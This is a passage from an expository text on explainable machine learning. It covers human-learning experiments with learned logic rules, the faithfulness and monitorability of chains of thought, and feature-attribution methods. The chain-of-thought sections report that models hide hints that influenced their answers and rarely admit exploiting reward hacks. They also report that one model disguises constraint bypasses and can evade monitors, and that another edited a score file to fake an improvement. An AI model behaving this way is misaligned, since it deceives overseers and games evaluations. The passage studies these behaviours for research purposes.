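The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry so that students could not rely on what they knew about families. The students read a list of facts such as q1(ab,ac), meaning that reaction q1 turns substance ab into substance ac. They also saw which pairs of substances passed a test called "exothermic". A pair passes if two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second. For example, ac and an pass because q2 turns ac into ag and q1 turns ag into an. Metagol found four clauses, one for each sequence of two reactions.

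One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule from the examples. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one was right. The scores exclude this student. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions, then read Metagol's clauses and averaged 5.24 on a second set. Another 21 students did an unrelated task before reading the clauses, and averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not significant, so trying to find the rule first did not clearly help.

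The comparison between 1.76 and 4.33 is more reliable, because neither group had answered such questions before. However, the questions had the same structure as those about grandparents, where random guessing would give an average of 3 correct answers. A score of 1.76 therefore suggests that many students ticked the "don't know" option, and that some of the gain came from a greater willingness to answer. Four of the five yes-or-no questions about grandparents also have the answer "true", so someone who ticked "true" every time would get 4 points without understanding anything.

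The verdicts on the five hypotheses from both experiments were:

| Hypothesis | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long inspection goes with poor comprehension | confirmed | correlation of −0.38 between time and score |
| Recognising the concept goes with good comprehension | confirmed | 1 to 2.7 more correct answers, depending on the program |
| Lower textual complexity goes with good comprehension | partly confirmed | one condition for great-grandparent, p = 0.09 |
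| Taking long to name a concept goes with a wrong name | partly confirmed | significant only in some conditions, and not true of ancestor |
| People do better with the machine's rule than with examples alone | confirmed | 5.24 against 1.76 |

With a correlation of −0.38, time accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores, so timing readers is a poor substitute for testing them. The conclusion about textual complexity also seems stronger than the evidence supports, since it rests on one marginal result among several conditions.

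### When an explanation makes people play worse

A correct rule can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game using rules that a logic programming system had learned by playing it. Their first three trials, which used noughts and crosses, showed no consistent effect. They thought the adults already knew the game too well and the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

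They then designed the Island Game, which has the same structure but looks different. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A "pair" is two of a player's territories in a possible winning set whose third territory is free. The system learned rules for three kinds of position:

- To win in one move, complete a set.
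- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can then block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

The main comparison was between two groups of 29 online workers with average scores on a first test. Everyone practised on nine positions and saw the correct answers. One group also saw the system's rules as short texts with highlighted boards, which showed why one move was right and the other wrong. On a second test, this group did better than the other at winning in two moves (p = 0.028), with no clear difference at winning in one. At winning in three, the group that had seen explanations did worse than before the training (p = 0.005). With a strict correction for three comparisons, only this decline would remain significant.

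Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", which sets two limits on a helpful explanation. The first concerns the number of possible programs among which a learner has to find the right one:

m^n × p^((1 + j)·n)

Here m is the number of templates, p the number of known predicates, j the largest number of conditions in a clause, and n the number of clauses. In the game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so there are 1,024 possible programs with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. The rule for winning in three has seven clauses when written out in full. People who learn only part of it may play worse than if they had relied on their own judgement.

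The second limit concerns the work of applying a rule, which the researchers estimate by counting the symbols in every expression a person has to keep in mind. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each position on it. Finding a single legal move takes 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the question with its answer and 1 for the success. A rule can help only if applying it takes fewer symbols than solving the problem with the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in one move takes no fewer, but counting pairs saves players from imagining every reply to a move that wins in two.

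This account fits the results, but the researchers estimated the first limit from the same experiment, using participants' written descriptions of their strategies. They concluded that online workers could manage about two clauses and students about four. Only one rule exceeded the limit, and it was also the rule for the hardest positions. A test with new rules of different lengths would be more convincing. The student group adds little evidence because the comparison included only nine people, two of whom had learned without explanations.

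The descriptions also show that people can play well without being able to say how. In another group of 30 online workers, those who had seen explanations gave 37 answers, of which only 2 described well how to win in two moves. The researchers mostly asked about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, so this count probably understates what the workers knew.

### Teaching the parts first

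A reader benefits from an auxiliary concept only after understanding it, so teaching that concept first may help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* tests this with merge sort, a method that repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones. If a learning system already has the concept of merging, its sorting program needs three clauses instead of five.

The participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. The analysis included 79 of the 124 online workers, those whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Some learned to merge before they learned to sort, and others learned in the opposite order. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging that came from learned clauses.

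People who learned to merge first were significantly better at sorting than people who learned to sort first. However, everyone took the sorting test last, so those who had trained on sorting first did the merging tasks in between and may have forgotten more. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out such effects. The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores.

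The explanations may have changed how people sorted. The researchers compared the order in which each person weighed the fruits with 24 sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number who used a method like quick sort, which divides a list around one item, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. This group's answers averaged 0.83 with that method and 0.73 with other methods. But people who learned merging first without explanations averaged at least 0.83 whichever method they used, so the new strategy gave the group with explanations no overall advantage.

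### Explanations written by language models

In these trials, experts had to write templates that turned clauses into ordinary sentences. In 2025, Muggleton and colleagues tried to automate this work with language models. The task was to find one faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the best point to test first. A good test divides the possible faults into two equal groups, so either result eliminates half of them. With eight possible faults, an even split gives 1 bit of information, while separating one fault from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits.

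A logic programming system learned this strategy as a set of clauses. Two language models trained on code described the clauses in English, another model combined their descriptions into an explanation, and three models scored the results. These explanations scored higher than the experts' templates from the earlier studies. However, when the researchers checked the best explanations by hand, they found that some with high scores contained a critical error because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

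They then compared 144 people in three groups. Forty practised without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone received feedback while practising. The test covered circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, which all reward the same strategy. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three domains.

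The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first test question. In this subgroup, the experts' short explanations raised scores on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with practice alone, while the language models' explanations made no difference. This is weak evidence, because the researchers looked for it only after the planned analysis had found nothing. It does fit the idea of a cognitive window, since the language models' explanations were longer. The scoring instructions may have encouraged the extra length by asking the judges to consider depth and level of detail.

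DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, wrote the explanations that people read. Later models may write more useful explanations, but a high score from another language model would not be enough to show that they do.

### Small domains and teachable rules

The chemistry experiment is the clearest success so far, and it took about 20 minutes. Nearly all the students failed to find the rule from a short list of examples, but they might have succeeded with more time or more examples. None of the trials retested people days later, so the results don't show whether people would still apply a rule correctly the following week.

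The researchers also chose concepts with short, exact definitions and error-free examples. Muggleton and colleagues note that people benefit only when the machine learning is effective. If the bank's program returned the cruder rule "approve anyone without a recent default", trainees might learn it perfectly and repeat its mistakes. Many useful models may have no accurate description of four clauses or fewer, and these experiments provide no evidence about how to teach such models.

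Feedback may also matter as much as the explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses 74 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. When people received explanations and also found out whether their decisions were right, the person and AI together tended to outperform either alone. When they received explanations but no feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two. These studies concern advice on individual decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about how people learn rules. The trials with games, fruit and circuits all gave feedback during training, so we can't tell from them how well their explanations would work without it.

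*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for AI systems that do research, and that different scientists may need different explanations. Ultra-strong learning would be harder to test in research than in the experiments that taught students about grandparents, because the researchers in those experiments knew the correct answers in advance. Scientists could learn a machine's new rule and apply it consistently, but they would still need experiments to find out whether it is true.

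## Do the words a system writes beside its answer show how it was reached?

A bank could also ask a language model to decide on a loan and give its reasons. The model might print "Refused, because of a recent default". These words make the model comprehensible in Doran and colleagues' sense, although its workings stay opaque. The stated reason is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision, but readers may find it convincing even if it isn't.

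### Rationales and chains of thought

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each by running the text so far through its layers. If the model writes "refuse" first and its reasons afterwards, the written reasons can't have influenced the decision, because they didn't exist yet. Such a text, called a rationale, may be accurate, but the model could write reasons for somebody else's decision in the same way, by continuing a text that already contains the decision.

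A model writes its chain of thought before its answer. Each step it writes becomes part of its input, so later steps and the answer can use earlier results. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains, usually by rewarding correct answers.

Writing the chain first makes it possible for the chain to affect the answer, but doesn't guarantee it. The model can still read the applicant's file while it answers, so information can bypass the chain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain complete if it captures everything in the prompt that matters to the answer:

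I(P; A given C) ≈ 0

Here P is the prompt, C is the chain, A is the answer, and I is the information that P still provides about A once C is known. The chain is incomplete if it mentions only a guarantor and the absence of a default but the model also relies on the applicant's postcode.

One way to prevent a bypass is to have the model translate the question into program code, which a separate program then runs to get the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this method to Lyu and colleagues and notes that it doesn't suit open-ended questions. How the model translates the question remains opaque, as does the network that supplies the symbols to a logic program.

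### Hint tests

A tester can check whether a text omits an influence only by knowing of at least one influence on the answer, so the usual method is to plant a hint. Suppose the bank's model refuses Ben, who has a guarantor and a recent default. The tester adds the line "A senior loan officer thinks Ben should be approved" to his file. The model now approves him and writes, "Ben has a guarantor who will repay the loan if he cannot." If the model always gives the same output for the same file, the added line must have changed the decision, but the text doesn't mention it. If the line changes 40 applicants' decisions and the model reports using it for 10 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%.

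Turpin and colleagues used such tests in 2023 and found that suggested answers influenced language models that never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, with six types of hint:

- sycophancy: an expert supposedly favours an answer
- consistency: the model supposedly chose that answer before
- visual pattern: the layout of the question points to the answer
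- metadata: hidden-looking labels in the question contain an answer key
- grader hacking: the prompt gives away what the marking program expects
- unethical information: the answer supposedly comes from unauthorised access.

Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so the models probably didn't omit it for lack of space. Training with rewards for correct answers raised disclosure modestly at first, then had no further effect. When training taught models to exploit the hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

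These rates are low, but ordinary language models may do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each of the 498 questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young suggests the increase may reflect his more explicit hints, his broader definition of disclosure, and possible changes to the model since the first test.

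The definition greatly affects the results, as Young showed by judging the same chains with two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any chain with certain key phrases, such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three language models judged only the rest.

| Hint | Changed answers | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, phrases and panel |
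|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sycophancy row suggests that the models nearly always mentioned the expert, but in almost half of cases did not present the expert's opinion as the reason for their answer. A chain can therefore mention the fact that decided the answer and still give a misleading account of its role. Nobody labelled the chains by hand, so it's unclear which method was more accurate.

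Young also searched for keywords separately in the chains and in the final answers that users see. About 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt only asked the models to select one option, so many answers may have left out the hint because they were short. Either way, a bank that shows applicants only the final answer would withhold much of the evidence.

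A hint test covers only the influence the tester planted. The model's explanations might mention every remark by a senior officer and still omit the effect of a postcode that nobody thought to test.

### Editing and cutting the text

Another kind of test changes the chain instead of the prompt. Suppose the model writes, "Ben has a guarantor. He defaulted recently. The bank refuses anyone with a recent default," and then refuses him. A tester changes the second sentence to "He has not defaulted recently", deletes the third, and lets the model continue. If it now approves Ben, the decision depended on the chain. If it still refuses him, it probably used the default recorded in his file.

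The tester can also cut the chain after "Ben has a guarantor" and ask for a decision at once. If the model already refuses Ben, it did not need to write the other two sentences to reach that decision.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a chain is weak evidence about the computation if edits hardly affect the answer, and better evidence if targeted edits reliably change it. But a model that uses the file to correct a false sentence in its chain would appear to ignore the chain, even though it read it closely. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) therefore cuts chains short at successive steps instead of editing them, and measures the model's confidence in its answer at each cut.

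Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut, corrupted and paraphrased the chains of thought of Claude models. According to Young, they found that the chain's effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. Later work shows that the effect also varies within a single chain. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open-weight models settled on an answer with when the answer appeared in the text. The two points often differed, most commonly because a model kept writing after it had settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that steps written after a model had settled had little effect on the final answer. A reader may mistake these later steps for the reasoning that produced the answer, though only the earlier steps could have produced it.

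Even a chain that affects the answer may contain bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't show that the chain is a valid derivation of it. Someone has to check the steps to establish that the derivation is valid.

### Tasks that need the written steps

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful evidence. If the bank's model writes that it approved Ben because a senior officer wanted it to, an auditor has found a problem, even if the chain omits other factors.

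The case for relying on chains is strongest when the model can't do the task without them. A standard network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform before it writes the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model could refuse Ben without writing any steps first, since it only has to detect the default. It would probably have to write down the balances as it went to work out what he would owe after each of 360 monthly payments.

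*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that in 2025 both Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx found that chains of thought tended to be faithful when the model needed them to perform well. Hint tests mostly examine cases where the model doesn't need a chain, because it can copy the suggested answer without reasoning. Low disclosure in those tests is therefore weak evidence about chains for long calculations. But even a model that needs to write out its reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it, or use words in unusual senses. A chain could carry information its words don't state, as concept scores do when they leak.

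### Monitorability

Instead of asking whether a chain is a full account, researchers can ask whether a reader can learn a particular fact from it. They call this monitorability. The reader is usually another language model, called the monitor, and *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests ask whether a change to the input, such as a hint, influenced the model.
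- Process tests ask whether the text contains evidence of a valid route to a correct answer.
- Outcome-property tests ask about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on an impossible coding task.

A common score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of the approvals influenced by a senior officer and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every approval has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0.

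OpenAI used this score for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its chains are less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors given only the chain did worse with Astra than with Sol at most chain lengths, although the gap narrowed for longer chains. Monitors given only the actions and final answers did better with Astra, while those given everything generally did worse.

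Most of the decrease came from shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In two test settings, however, Astra scored lower even when its chains were as long as Sol's. One of these settings tests whether a patient's stated opinion influences answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains seemed independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a bank that checked only the chains would miss some of these mentions.

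Word choice mattered too. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary code organisation. Sol was also the monitor, which may have made chains in its own style easier for it to interpret, so a comparison with an unrelated monitor would be useful.

OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but the decreases described here occurred without such instructions. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, which is a reason to worry less about Astra's behaviour but doesn't make Astra's chains more informative.

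When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing a chain, the model could still do far more tasks than earlier models could. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks models can do without a chain may have grown about tenfold in length, measured in human working time. Fewer tasks now require the model to write down its steps, which weakens the argument based on such tasks. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra without a chain.

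Astra's "looped" design lets the network repeat some of its layers before it writes the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they worried that other companies might take this technique further, until models did all their reasoning without text. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

### Representations that a model can put into words

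If a model doesn't write down its intermediate steps, some of them may still exist inside it in a form close to words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for them in Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score at a chosen layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

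W·J·h

where h is the list of activations at that layer. J describes how a small change in h affects the last layer, at the same position or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts. W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last activations into token scores. A high score for "spider" means that these activations generally make the model more likely to write "spider" at some point, even if it doesn't do so this time.

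For example, the researchers gave a model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so in those cases the model used the unstated word to reach its answer.

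Patterns of this kind never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. An experiment with a Spanish passage shows that the rest matters too. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify the language as French, and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have used information about the language that the swap did not change.

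In a similar experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in the right places, but the lens showed no numbers while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. Asking a model about its work can therefore make the lens show a word that the model did not use in the work. A model that explained its line breaks by giving the character count might state the right number but still misdescribe how it chose where to break the line.

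The researchers also removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position, across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but at the strongest setting its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This is good evidence that a written chain can partly replace the internal patterns, which is a premise of the argument from long calculations.

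The lens can also reveal words that a chain or answer leaves out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes this as a sign of the model's intention, but the word could also describe what the model was doing.

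The method has gaps. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer, and 101 did at double strength. The lens's output is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could show "default" for Ben but not "recent default" as one concept. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so those findings are not limited to Claude.

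## How is an output linked to the inputs that produced it?

A researcher can calculate from the model itself how much each input contributed to an output, without relying on the model's written reasons. The result is an attribution, a number for each input feature that measures its contribution. The inputs are the three facts in an applicant's file for the loan model, the tokens of the prompt for a language model, and the pixels for an image classifier.

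The standard methods can give the same applicant very different numbers. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of these differences to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and conclude that every method depends on some such choice. In the loan model, the effect of each choice is easy to work out by hand.

### The output feature

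The researcher first has to choose an output feature, the part of the output to explain, because an input can affect one feature without affecting another. The loan unit has a score, x1 + x2 − 2·x3, and a decision. Applicant (1,1,0), who has an income, a guarantor and no recent default, has a score of 2. Without the income, the score would fall to 1, but the model would still approve the applicant.

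A classifier with several classes calculates a score for each and usually turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p_c = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Here s_c is the score of class c. Each probability depends on all the scores, so an input can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the score of another. Some researchers therefore explain the score before softmax, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* does for a network that analyses how people walk. Each class needs its own attribution. *What is relevant in a text document?* calculates one for every possible topic of a text, so the same word can count for one topic and against another.

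In a language model, every token in the vocabulary is a class. Suppose the bank's language model gives "approve" a score of 5 and "refuse" a score of 4, and the sentence "Please answer in one word" raised both by 2. An attribution for the score of "approve" would credit the sentence with 2 points, although the sentence didn't favour approval over refusal. An attribution for the difference between the two scores would credit the sentence with 0.

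A difference of 1 means that "approve" is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as "refuse". Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such differences in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to investigate why a language model wrote a wrong token instead of a right one.

To score an answer of several tokens, researchers can add up the tokens' log probabilities, which gives the log probability of the whole answer. *ABLE* (2026) does this for the options in multiple-choice questions. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the whole next-token distribution and the model's uncertainty. A prompt token can make a model less certain without favouring any particular word, and an attribution for a single word's score could miss this.

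### Gradients and saturation

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Training software already calculates gradients for the weights, in a "backward pass" through the network, and can calculate them for the inputs in the same way. In a weighted sum, the gradient for each input is its weight. Multiplying it by the input's value gives that input's contribution to the sum, and the same formula works for any network with gradients:

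a_i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

This is gradient times input. For applicant (1,1,0), it gives 1, 1 and 0, which add up to the loan score of 2.

The decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is useless. A smooth version is

F(x) = sigmoid(10·(x1 + x2 − 2·x3 − 0.5))

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. F is 0.007 for an applicant with none of the three facts, 0.993 for one with only an income, and 0.9999997 for applicant (1,1,0). The last value is so close to 1 that a small change in income hardly affects it. The gradient for x1 is about 3 in a million, and so is the gradient for x2. Gradient times input therefore gives almost nothing to either the income or the guarantor, although the model would refuse an applicant who had neither.

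A model's output can flatten as a feature changes, so the gradient for that feature is zero at the input even though the feature affected the output. Researchers call this saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider it a fundamental weakness of gradient methods. They require a method to give a feature a non-zero attribution if an input and a reference input differ only in that feature and have different outputs. They call this requirement sensitivity.

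Gradient times input also depends on how the bank records the facts. It gives an attribution of 0 to every input whose value is 0, so the absence of a default gets 0 when the bank records it as 0. If the bank instead recorded "no recent default" as 1, the score would be x1 + x2 + 2·(no recent default) − 2, and the absence of a default would get an attribution of 2 for the same applicant.

### Integrated gradients

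Sundararajan and colleagues avoid saturation by measuring gradients at many points between the actual input x and a baseline x′, the reference input for the comparison. Their method, integrated gradients, has the formula

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

A program approximates the integral as follows:

1. It moves from the baseline to the input in equal steps, changing all the features together.
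2. It calculates the gradient at each step.
3. It averages the gradients for each feature and multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's value in the input and in the baseline.

With the baseline (0,0,0), the program for applicant (1,1,0) runs through inputs such as (0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0). The output rises most steeply around (0.25, 0.25, 0), where the score passes the threshold. Integrating the gradients along this path gives about 0.497 each for income and guarantor. Default gets 0 because its value is 0 in both the baseline and the applicant's input.

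The attributions add up to 0.993, which is exactly F(1,1,0) − F(0,0,0). This property is called completeness, and a developer can use it to check the approximation. With only 4 steps, the formula gives 0.642 for each of the first two inputs. The total is 1.28, well above 0.993, so 4 steps are too few. With 20 steps, it gives 0.495 for each, a total of 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Each step takes one run of the network and one backward pass.

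The researchers used the method to find faults in their networks. One network classified questions by the type of answer they need, and its attributions showed that it used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms of a molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design that made all such atoms contribute identically.

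Sundararajan's group derived the method from requirements, or axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separates an error by the attribution method from odd behaviour by the network. Besides completeness, which implies sensitivity, the axioms are:

- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions.
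- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), this would be desirable for models that vote.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" cites a proof by Friedman (2004) that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, always meet the axioms other than symmetry. The straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single route that always meets symmetry too. However, averaging over several routes can also satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms don't single out integrated gradients.

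### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations* takes a different approach: it starts with the output score and shares it out backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call each unit's share its relevance. A unit k passes its relevance R_k to each unit i that feeds into it, in proportion to what i contributed:

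R(i from k) = R_k × (a_i·w_ik) / (sum of a_h·w_hk over all units h that feed into k)

Here a_i is the output of unit i, and w_ik is the weight of its connection to unit k. The relevance of unit i is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds into. The conservation rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the output score.

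A small network with two hidden units, h and g, can show how this works. Unit h outputs the loan score, s, and g outputs s − 1, but each outputs 0 if its value would be negative. The network's output is h − g, which is 1 for every approved kind of applicant and 0 for every refused kind. For applicant (1,1,0), h is 2 and g is 1, so the output is 1.

1. The output has a relevance of 1.
2. Unit h contributed 2 and unit g contributed −1, so they receive relevances of 2 and −1.
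3. Income and guarantor contributed equally to both units. From h they receive 1 each, and from g they receive −0.5 each.
4. Income and guarantor therefore end up with 0.5 each, and default with 0.

The gradient of this network is 0 at (1,1,0), because h and g rise together and cancel out. LRP avoids this saturation, but only because the formula ignores the constant −1 in unit g. If the constant counts as another input, g passes −1 each to income and guarantor and +1 to the constant. Income and guarantor end up with 0, and the constant gets all the relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to treat such constants, including leaving them out and dividing their relevance equally among the inputs.

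Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation alone permits many solutions, some of them meaningless. In one of their examples, every input counts in favour of a positive score, even inputs that lowered it.

LRP also violates implementation invariance, because its results depend on the order of the network's calculations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, using a rule that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network calculates (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it calculates 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give 8 each in both cases. LRP's advantage is that it takes little computation, only one run of the network and one backward pass.

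### Occlusion

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, removes one input feature at a time and measures how much the output falls:

a_i = F(x) − F(x without feature i)

Altering one feature at a time and rerunning the model is the easiest method to explain to an applicant, because the explanation is the result of an experiment on the model. The method satisfies implementation invariance and doesn't require access to the weights, but it needs one additional run for each feature.

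Occlusion misses inputs that can replace each other. Applicant (1,1,0) would still be approved after losing either the income or the guarantor, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. Removing features in pairs would show that at least one of the two is necessary, but a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs. Occlusion can also assign too much credit. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, setting any one number to zero reduces the output by 24, so each number gets 24 and the scores total 72, although the output is 24.

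### LIME

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the surrogate g that minimises

sum over samples z of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, π(z) is a weight that is larger for samples closer to the actual input, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The usual steps are:

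1. Describe the input in parts that people recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Create samples by removing random parts, and run the model on each one.
3. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original.
4. Select a small number of parts and fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs. The weights in this sum are the attributions.

The loan model is small enough for LIME to use every possible sample. Suppose LIME may change any of the three facts for applicant (1,1,0), and each change halves a sample's weight. The best-fitting sum then has coefficients of 0.22 each for income and guarantor, and 0.89 for the absence of a default.

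These numbers depend on how quickly the weights fall. If all eight kinds of applicant have equal weight, the attributions are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. If the weight falls to a tenth with each change, they are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.99, which is close to what occlusion would give if "removing" a fact meant reversing it. A user who sees only the attributions may not know that they depend on the width of the neighbourhood. In a larger model, the random choice of samples also affects the result, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME's surrogate.

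LIME can still expose serious problems. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that told messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

On a laptop, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds, while explaining one prediction of an image network took about 10 minutes. A weighted sum of parts also can't express every cause. For example, it can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", since no single patch of the image is responsible for its tone.

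### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model, a program starts from a baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output that follows its switch. This credit depends on the order of the switches, so the program averages it over all possible orders.

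Applicant (1,1,0) differs from the baseline (0,0,0) only in income and guarantor. Whichever of the two is changed first turns the refusal into an approval, and changing the other has no further effect. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for income, 1/2 for guarantor and 0 for the third feature.

With the baseline (0,0,1), an applicant with only a recent default, all three features have to change:

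| Order of changes | Feature that turns refusal into approval |
|---|---|
| income, guarantor, default | default |
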